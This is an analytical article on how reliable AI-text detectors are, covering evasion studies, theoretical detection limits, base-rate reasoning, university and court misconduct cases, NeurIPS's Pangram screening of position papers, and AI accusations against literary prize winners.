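Many people who use AI text probably edit it by cutting sentences, adding examples and replacing words they would never use. Epoch AI did not test this. In the closest experiment, Shill and Nandi used a program to swap some words for synonyms, and the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. The synonyms tended to be less predictable than the original words, which made Binoculars more likely to classify the texts as human.

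The two trained classifiers in the test lost much less, but they had caught few texts to begin with. One fell from 24% to 16% and the other from 23% to 17%. Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers, so they may resist word swaps too, but this would need to be tested. A person who edits seriously also changes the order and content of a text, which a word-swapping program does not.

A journalist at the news site Indicator tested the detector Pangram by hand and found that small changes to short passages could reverse its classification. Pangram labelled 86% of a set of 588 AI samples as human, but those samples were built around a weakness found in earlier trials, so the figure shows how serious that weakness is rather than how often ordinary cheating succeeds. The journalist was relatively impressed by how well Pangram withstood attempts to evade it.

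### Altering the human texts too

Most tests of evasion alter the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi argue that this is unfair, because human writing also goes through grammar correctors, reformatting and paraphrasing tools before anyone submits it. If only the AI texts have been altered, a detector can score well by recognising the alteration.

The clearest case is invisible characters, which change a detector's input but not what a person sees. One simple detector based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 on clean text. This rose to 0.996 when only the AI texts contained the characters, but fell to 0.58 when the human texts contained them too, and the detector then flagged 98% of those human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A simple cleaning step before scoring brought the false positive rate back to 1%, so any organisation that runs its own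 detector should include one. Across two collections of text, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration seemed to raise AUROC in the usual test, which alters only the AI texts. None showed a statistically significant gain once the human texts were altered in the same way.

Paraphrasing is a harder problem because cleaning can't undo it. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Shill and Nandi count these as false accusations. That seems right for a contest judged on ideas, but the paraphraser is an AI system, and a writer who used it would have broken a rule like the Caine Prize's.

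Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, count the same kind of flag as a success. They built a matched dataset from 1,800 human texts. For each one, four open AI models wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the untouched human texts, the two best detectors flagged these shares:

| Type of text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
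|---|---|---|
| AI text | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| AI text, rewritten by the same model | 83.0% | 78.3% |
| Human text, rewritten by AI | 15.1% | 30.8% |

The 15.1% for Binoculars is almost the same as the 14% that Shill and Nandi found. One study treats this as too many flags and the other as too few. Which is right depends on the contest's rules.

The detectors flagged far more of the rewritten texts that had begun as AI writing, even though the two rewritten groups were closely matched on model, topic and rewriting instructions. Some trace of the original evidently survives a rewrite. Perrone and Romano caution that the gap also depends on how heavily the models changed each text, so origin may not explain all of it. They also used small models, and commercial detectors can behave quite differently. Pangram, for example, flagged most of the AI-refined academic texts.

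### What the detectors respond to

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that commercial detectors often classify text as human when it comes from a model without instruction training, the extra stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. This suggests that the detectors mainly recognise the habits of AI assistants rather than anything common to all machine writing. That would explain why they do so well on ordinary AI text, since almost everyone who uses AI to write uses an assistant, and why they do worse when a model imitates someone else's style.

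### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

Better training may close particular gaps, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that every detector faces a mathematical limit that depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two are. For each possible text, there is a probability that a human source would produce it and a probability that an AI source would. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities across all texts. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

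The share of AI texts that a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, which ranges from 0 when their distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If TV is 0.2, any detector that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 21% of AI texts.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the false positive rate. The best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line and reaches 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area it misses is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

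AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, that gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models write more like people, which would eventually make reliable detection impossible.

The same inequality can be used in reverse to show how far away that point was in mid-2026. TV must be at least the share of AI texts caught minus the false positive rate. On Epoch AI's scientific passages, the hardest genre, GPTZero caught 76% of the imitations and flagged none of the human texts. Allowing for the small sample, TV was therefore around 0.76 or higher, which puts the ceiling on AUROC at about 0.97 or higher. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain why misses in that test were so common in one genre and so rare in another.

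Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit applies to a single sample, and that a checker can often get more samples. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2. A checker judging by one text is right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of 25 independent texts from the same source raises that to about 85%, and 101 texts raise it to about 98%. In general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV means collecting about four times as many.

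Their experiments used older models, but the results fit the theory. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better as the texts got longer.

Which side is right depends on whether human and AI writing remain different and whether each new sample provides fresh evidence of that difference. If TV falls to zero, even a thousand essays won't help. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that it stays above zero, and their basic result also assumes independent samples from a single source. They extend the result to dependent sentences, such as those in a story, but detection then requires more text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) sees no contradiction between the two results. He notes that more text can never make the best possible detector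 worse, but that without such assumptions its errors may not shrink towards zero.

These assumptions fit a social media account with thousands of automated posts well. But a student may write nine essays and have AI produce the tenth, and pooling all ten would hide the AI-written one. A prize usually receives a single story from each entrant, so there is nothing to pool.

Schnell also points out that neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution. Schoolchildren, novelists and scientists write differently, and an AI system's output changes with the model, the prompt and later revision. Each pairing of human and AI writing has its own total variation distance (TV), so a detector that separates one pair almost perfectly may do badly on another. Ordinary users don't choose their pairing with the detector in mind, but an evader can look for the one with the most overlap.

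## How much does a detector's flag prove about one person?

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the chance that AI wrote it. That chance depends on the detector's false positive rate, the share of AI text it catches, and the base rate (the share of submissions that are AI-made), so the false positive rate alone isn't enough to work it out.

### From an error rate to a single essay

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and flags 1% of human text. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 10, it flags 9 of those and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so slightly less than half of its flags are right.

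| AI-written essays out of 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the base rate, β the share of AI texts that the detector catches and α its false positive rate, then:

P(AI | flag) = βp / (βp + α(1 − p))

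A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, β/α, which here is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, just short of even. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is 9,000, and a flag is strong evidence at almost any realistic base rate. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether the very low false positive rates measured for the best commercial detectors hold for the kind of text in question.

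The catch rate matters much less than the false positive rate. At a base rate of 10%, if evasion halves the catch rate from 90% to 45%, 83% of flags are still right. If the catch rate stays at 90% but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10%, only half of flags are right.

An organisation can estimate the base rate, p, from the share of submissions its detector flags, f, using p = (f − α) / (β − α). If the detector above flags 19 essays in 1,000, the estimate is (0.019 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 1%, and the organisation should expect roughly half of those flags to be wrong. The estimate is reliable only if the detector's error rates hold for the organisation's own submissions. A group estimate also doesn't show which individuals used AI, a limitation that *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) acknowledges for its own measurements of AI use in published papers.

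The base rate must also be the rate of conduct that the rules forbid. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) discusses figures from Turnitin's detector, in which only 10% of submissions contained more than 80% AI-written content. The article points out that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed. A teacher who took "more than 50%" as the base rate for cheating would greatly overestimate how much a flag proves.

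### Many tests, many chances of error

Suppose a student writes 40 essays during a degree, all without AI, and the university checks each one with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate. The chance that none gets a flag is 0.99^40, or 67%, so the student has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 0.4%.

A detector's errors on one student's work probably aren't independent. If it wrongly flags a student's style as a chatbot's once, it is likely to do so again. Fewer honest students then get a false flag than if errors were independent, but some of them get several, and a teacher may wrongly take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

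Applicants who submit several texts at once face the same problem. In the admissions data that Isley and colleagues studied, with five essays per applicant, false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay. GPTZero's false positive rate per essay also rose about tenfold when the researchers included its "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts.

Using several detectors and acting on any flag can also add false positives. If five detectors each flag 1% of human texts, together they flag between 1% (if they all flag the same texts) and 5% (if no two flag the same text). *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) treats the false positive rate of such combined screening as a main result, separate from the rate of any single detector.

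The risk is greatest when someone searches an archive for anything suspicious. If a journalist ran 5,000 prize stories from before chatbots existed through a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one flag would be 39%, and any flag would be wrong because the base rate is zero. A detector with a 1% rate would flag about 50 of the stories. In a search of newer stories, some flags may be right, but readers can't judge a report about one flagged author unless they know how many authors the journalist checked.

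### Choosing the error rate first

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution start by choosing a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept. Chicago Booth Review's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* gives 0.5% as an example. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compares how much AI text the detectors miss at those thresholds. If even the best one misses too much, the institution can use none.

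The method is needed because a score of 0.5 from one detector doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a large test collection for detectors. GLTR, an early detector based on word probabilities, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95. LLMDet, another open detector, still flagged 75.3% at 0.95, so it would exceed a 0.5% cap on false positives at every threshold in the table, while the detector Binoculars would stay within the cap at all of them.

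To set the threshold, an institution needs human texts like those it will receive. For scientific abstracts, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening* used a sample of 5,000 to set a false positive rate of 1%. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.5%, an institution would have to test it on about 600 human texts and find no errors.

A cap on false positives limits the share of honest people who get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. With a cap of 0.5% and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays, about 95% of flags are right if AI wrote 10% of the essays, but only 65% are right if it wrote 1%. An institution that wants 95% of flags to be right in the second case needs a cap of about 0.05%.

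### When the flag is right about the words

Even a correct flag may not show what the organisation wants to know. Jessica builds a small decision model from the example of the scientific conference. In it, 40% of authors have their own ideas and do much of their own writing (type A), 40% leave both largely to AI (type B), and 20% have their own ideas but use AI wording (type C). The conference wants to reject only type B.

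An almost perfect detector flags types B and C equally often and type A almost never, so β cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(B | flag) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C)

Whether to reject a flagged paper then depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let c_FP be the harm of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the harm of passing an unacceptable one. Rejecting is better when P(B | flag), the probability that a flagged paper is unacceptable, is above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass, the cut-off is 2/3. Jessica's guessed proportions give 0.4 / 0.6, which is exactly 2/3, so rejecting and passing the paper are equally good choices for the conference.

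Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the decision to reject. If type C makes up 25% of authors, with the extra 5% coming from type A, the probability falls to 0.62 and the conference shouldn't reject on a flag alone. The same is true at the original proportions if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the cut-off rises to 3/4. Jessica leaves out authors who take ideas from AI and write them up themselves, or who disguise AI text very well, on the assumption that they are rare. If they are common, the detector misses more of the people the conference most wants to catch.

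Detectors may also flag authors who write their own papers. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), an older open model, LLaMA-2-7B, made extremely minor edits to human texts. Pangram then flagged 42.56% of the edited texts as AI, and GPTZero flagged 64.71%. Jessica's model counts only verdicts of 100% AI, which polishing may trigger less often. But an organisation that acts on weaker verdicts would also flag type A authors who had asked a chatbot to check their grammar.

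The rule for weighing errors also applies to student discipline. A university that considers punishing an innocent student ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go should act only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. The first row of the table gives exactly that probability, but only on the assumption that one essay in ten is AI-written.

### What universities did with scores

In the best-known case, Bergin (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had used AI technology to accuse about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, and that many had done nothing wrong. About 90% of the cases involved AI use, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all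 referrals after investigation. One nursing student spent six months under investigation, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for jobs. The university dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

The dismissals don't give the detector's false positive rate, because they are a share of accused students rather than of honest ones. They also don't show how many of the remaining accusations were correct. NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* describes a process in which students had to prove their innocence, which someone who kept no drafts may be unable to do.

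Washington State University cancelled its use of Turnitin's detector in 2026. Its memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026), reports that 33% of hearing board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detection result without supporting evidence. The university also objected that instructors could see the score but students could not.

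Other institutions kept their detectors but limited what a score could prove. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal, in *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, that instructors must have additional evidence to meet its standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Turnitin also advises against penalising a student on its score alone. As the table shows, at a false positive rate of 1%, a flag alone meets Buffalo's standard if AI wrote 10% of essays but not if it wrote 1%.

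Some students have cleared their names without going to court. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work. The OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, upheld another student's complaint because that student's university had not properly considered evidence, including the student's essay planning, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

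### What courts decided

The clearest student victory is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. He said he had not used AI to write it, and cited two other detectors that put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. On January 28, 2026, a Nassau County Supreme Court judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

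The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin was accurate. She relied on an email that she thought undermined the accusation, in which the professor said he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other detectors, and let the official who issued the finding handle the appeal. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Adelphi could have obtained better evidence by interviewing Newby's tutors and examining the files he used to write the essay.

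The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for using AI in an eight-hour qualifying exam that forbade it. Graders had found that examples and phrasing in his answers nearly matched ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). A federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his answers, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.

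Yang had months of notice, an advocate, a hearing with cross-examination and an appeal, so the procedure was much stronger than Adelphi's. The evidence is harder to assess. Some people recognise AI text very well, but the admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested were far less accurate than a commercial detector. A panel that trusts a grader's impression over a detector's score may replace a measured error rate with an unknown and possibly higher one.

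German courts have dealt with the burden of proof more explicitly. *KI in Prüfungen* (Schwarz, 2026), a lawyer's survey of the case law, describes a rule that lets an examiner prove cheating from first appearances. The facts must fit a typical pattern that general experience links to cheating, and nothing in the case may make another explanation a serious possibility. If either condition fails, the examining authority has to prove the cheating by ordinary evidence, and the student wins if the matter stays unclear. A flag that is right about half the time could hardly meet the first condition by itself.

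In a case before the Hamburg administrative court in December 2025, the school could compare a pupil's reading log for English class with a written class test the pupil took on the same book 11 days after handing in the log. The teacher noticed marked differences in spelling, syntax and grammar (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, 2025). The court refused the pupil's urgent application against the failing grade, according to heise online's *Court: ChatGPT in school is deception even without an explicit ban*.

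Two rulings from Kassel on February 25, 2026 show how severe the penalties can be. The court classed unauthorised AI use as serious deception, according to Hochschule Stralsund's *Einsatz von generativen KI-Systemen* (2026). Schwarz reports that one student's ruling is final and the other's case has gone to appeal. A Dubai court also upheld a master's student's dismissal in 2026. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (2026) mentions fabricated references in that case. Fabricated references are much easier to verify than a style of writing, because anyone can check whether a cited book exists.

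### Should organisations use detectors at all?

The best argument for detectors is that they can narrow down whom to interview. Nobody can interview 1,000 students about their essays, but in the first example a detector narrows the group to 99, of whom 90 used AI. If a flag only starts the inquiry and the interview decides the outcome, a falsely flagged student faces an anxious week rather than the loss of a degree. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* suggests that this anxiety isn't trivial, though the study surveyed only 22 investigated students.

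Honest entrants also have an interest in detection, since they lose places and prizes to people who cheat. Without the software, people would still suspect cheating. The admissions officers marked down essays they suspected, and an applicant can't challenge a suspicion that nobody has written down.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges comparing a text from each group chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. This fits the study's hypothesis that warned writers would edit more carefully to sound human. A warning may therefore lead people to hide their AI use better instead of giving it up.

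Opponents of AI detectors argue that the tools catch the wrong people. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes a system that punishes people who use AI legitimately to present their ideas, while those who cheat with a humanizer escape. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) adds that universities use detection to fix, through discipline, problems they should have addressed when designing the assessment. Universities can learn very little from a conventional essay about how the student reached the answer, even with a detector score added after submission.

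These objections rule out treating a score as proof. They are weaker against using it to choose whom to investigate, provided that the organisation can investigate and its rules forbid the AI wording that the detector finds. A university with no staff to interview flagged students and no record of how they worked would do better to leave the detector off, because it would end up punishing people on the score alone.

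### What a fair procedure contains

First, the accused person needs to be told the specific charge, including the rule and the passages in question, and given enough time to answer. Yang submitted a 35-page defence before his hearing. But Australian Catholic University notified students at the end of the semester, which left them little time to respond, according to NDTV.

The organisation should also disclose the score. A percentage alone is hard to contest, so the organisation should include the product and version, the threshold, the false positive rate for similar texts and the number of texts or detectors it checked before finding this flag.

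The decision then needs independent evidence, which is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the detector. A second detector is often not independent, because a predictable style can mislead both. Drafts, fabricated references, a comparison with supervised work or a conversation about the essay are better evidence. As a hypothetical example, say 80% of honest students can explain their essays convincingly but only 20% of those who used AI can. If a student's flag has a 48% chance of being right, a convincing explanation lowers that chance to about 19% and a poor one raises it to 78%. The poor explanation would meet a more-likely-than-not standard, but more than one in five students in that position would still be innocent, which is too many for a penalty as serious as expulsion.

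Finally, someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal and be able to consider new evidence. At Adelphi the same official made the decision and heard the appeal, while at Minnesota a vice provost reviewed the panel's decision.

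## What happened when prizes and conferences acted on detector flags?

In 2026 a leading machine-learning conference that had banned AI-written papers in advance ran a detector on every paper in one of its tracks before review. It rejected almost a fifth of them, largely because of their scores. In the same year, outsiders ran the detector Pangram on work that four literary competitions had already honoured, and the organisers had to decide what to do after the accusations were public.

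### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

The NeurIPS conference has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's 2026 rule allowed AI tools in the research but required people to write most of the final paper (NeurIPS, 2026). In the writing, AI could do only "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

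The track's chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram, which divided each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimated the probability that each window contained AI text. A window was flagged if that probability was above 0.75, and a paper's score was the share of its windows that were flagged. A paper could therefore score 100% and still contain many human-written sentences. Of the submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

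The chairs had expected far fewer, so they scored papers from other venues for comparison. One set was 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers. Those papers predate ChatGPT.

| Source of papers | Scored 100% | Scored at least 90% | Scored at least 50% | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
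| FAccT 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |

Long windows can exaggerate AI use. If AI wrote half of a 300-word passage, Pangram may flag all 300 words. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words, first on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average score fell to 91%, and seven of the ten scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average was 62% and none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100-word windows, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

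Part of that fall comes from giving the detector less text to judge, as the ten ChatGPT papers show. But if all the high-scoring submissions had been like those ten, about 70% of them, or 30% of all submissions, would have stayed at or above 90%, and only 12.7% of all submissions did. Many authors had probably mixed their own passages with AI ones or edited the AI text, though the estimate is weak because it is based on only ten papers.

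The chairs also tested whether Pangram would flag AI help that the rule allowed. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 do anything from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 finished a passage that a person had started, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% or less.

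### Rejections and appeals

The final decisions combined the score on the 100-word windows with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
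| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence |

(About 123 submissions scored at least 90% on the shorter windows, so the 79 and the 22 presumably include some of them. The 123 papers in the last row are a different group.)

The chairs thus rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, with no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123, authors had until June 15, 13 days after NeurIPS published the decisions, to send a link to the paper's version history. They had to identify a version from before any AI editing, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the version they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards.

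The rule was about who wrote the words, but much of this dossier concerns who had the ideas. An author who worked out an argument and then had a chatbot rewrite every sentence could show that AI had added no substance, yet would still have broken the rule. An author who had used no AI would have no "before" and "after" versions to send, although the chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence. The rule, as the chairs reprinted it, contained no instruction to keep drafts.

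### Were the rejections justified?

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes how one author's complaint on Reddit set off a wider argument. Critics called the chairs' reasoning circular, worried about false positives and objected to using a closed-source tool. In a Reddit post summarised by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, one critic complained that the chairs had used an uncalibrated detector. The critic ran Pangram on the chairs' own papers and got scores between 24% and 69%, but added that such scores don't necessarily mean AI wrote the papers. None of those scores alone would have led to rejection, but the highest would have if the authors had declared no AI use.

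Calibration here means measuring how often Pangram flags position papers that people wrote. The 2022 papers provide a partial check, and it isn't circular because their dates show that ChatGPT didn't write them. None of the 159 papers scored high, so the true false positive rate is very likely below 2%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than 20 of the 969 submissions, far too few to explain action against 301 papers. The chairs reported this control only for the default windows, but shorter windows lowered scores wherever the chairs tried both.

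The control papers date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they can't show what happens to papers that authors polished with AI, as the rule allowed. Only the ten short passages test this, and although the detector flagged none of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Pangram did much worse on the lightly corrected essays that Rajendhran and colleagues tested. Scattered errors wouldn't get a paper rejected, since most of the rejections required flags on at least 80% of the windows. But if an author had a chatbot copy-edit the whole paper, the same error could occur in every window.

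The chairs also counted a second rejected paper by the same author as evidence. Someone who submits several papers alone may well be generating them, and *An analysis of AI-generated content*, which applied the NeurIPS method to another venue, found that solo-authored papers scored higher than average. But a detector that wrongly flags one of an author's papers tends to make the same mistake on the others, so the second flag may add little evidence.

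The lower limit of 50% for authors who declared no AI use is also awkward, because authors who truthfully made that declaration faced a stricter limit than authors who admitted to some use. A false declaration does make the breach worse. The risk to those who had used none was probably small, since none of the 159 human papers reached 50%.

The chairs mostly argued that the burden of uncertainty should fall on authors rather than reviewers. Reviewers can't tell an author who checked every AI sentence from one who checked none, so they have to check a paper full of AI prose themselves. The chairs saw too little benefit from AI writing in argumentative work to justify that extra checking. They thought there were too many apparent breaches to rely on declarations alone, and that authors who use AI heavily should keep records to prove they used it properly. Rejection without review is also a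 fairly light penalty, because the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

These are good reasons to ask authors for evidence, but they don't explain why authors were allowed to send it for 123 papers and not for 178. A high score makes extensive AI writing more likely, but a paper could also score high because its author put all of it through a permitted polish. The track's team was already preparing to read up to 123 dossiers. The chairs published their decisions before any appeals came in. A count of successful appeals would give a minimum for how many of the 178 papers had followed the rule.

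### Two winners whose prizes cleared them

NeurIPS screened every submission to the track, but at the literary prizes, outsiders chose which texts to check. In May, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named five regional winners from 7,806 entries, and the magazine *Granta* published their stories. Scroll.in reported that the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi then pointed to parts of "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, that he considered typical of ChatGPT. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Thrown Into Crisis* (2026) says that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies the effects of AI, ran the story through Pangram, which flagged it. According to *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal*, Pangram flagged Nazir's story and one other regional winner's as fully AI-generated, and a third as partly AI-generated.

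All five winners told the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, that they had not used AI. The Foundation at first relied on these assurances and on a judging process it called "robust", according to Lovelace in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*. It later examined the writers' drafts and notes and concluded that none of them had used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize. Tashfia reports that *Granta* had meanwhile ended its partnership with the competition. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said "perhaps we never will know" whether AI was used, according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*.

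The Caine Prize published more detail about its inquiry into "The Blue Fighter", which followed a report in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged the story. Its writer, Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI. Reviewers interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. The Caine Prize reports that he worked on the story from April to June 2025 and created four Word documents before the final submission, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He and the publisher also supplied documents showing how the story developed. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI to write the story, and the prize upheld the award.

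*The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had classed the stories of all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). These stories serve much the same purpose as the 2022 papers did for NeurIPS, but there are only 25 of them, and a detector that wrongly flags 11% of such stories would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Scroll.in also reported that, according to a Pangram researcher, no winning Commonwealth stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. With five regional winners a year since 2012, that adds about 65 stories, and the combined result suggests a false positive rate below about 3%.

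NPR notes that the accused authors in the disputes it covered were all nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told the broadcaster, "it is racism". In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. The best-known evidence for such bias is the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, which predates Pangram. The earlier winners' results also count against the idea that Pangram routinely flags African or Caribbean fiction.

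Even if a detector has no bias, people may choose unfairly whose work to check. If critics examine the Caine Prize for African Writing more closely than prizes that white authors usually win, nonwhite authors will face more accusations.

### A novel dropped from the Goncourt longlist

The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, did the opposite and withdrew a novel from consideration. Its longlist of 16 novels, announced on September 2, included *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien. Later that month, an anonymous social media account alleged that Pangram had identified excerpts of the book as almost entirely AI-written. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's developer had no doubt the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the analysis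 was statistical and left some uncertainty.

Orélien denied the accusation and said he was compiling a dossier with his publishers to prove he had written the book himself. He later said he had begun the novel in 2017, finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI only for research. He also admitted and apologised for plagiarism in some of his early work, but maintained that no sentence of the novel came from a machine.

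On September 25 the Académie removed the novel. Its statement cited the plagiarism and the "converging results" of analyses by researchers and journalists, and called the book "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in English in Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). One member, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the decision. The Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, later said that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used (RTL, 2026, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*).

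Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their errors are often correlated. The plagiarism was in other texts, so it bears on the author's honesty but doesn't show who wrote this one. Since the Académie gave both reasons together, nobody can tell whether it would have acted on the detector results alone.

More evidence came after the decision. In October Orélien stopped compiling the dossier, his publisher confirmed in The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations* (2026). That doesn't prove the accusation, since a person under heavy public attack may have other reasons to stop. Boréal, his Quebec publisher, had at first defended him but then commissioned an outside analysis of different versions of the manuscript. The analysis found "AI markers", and Boréal cut ties with him on October 21, according to The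 Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026).

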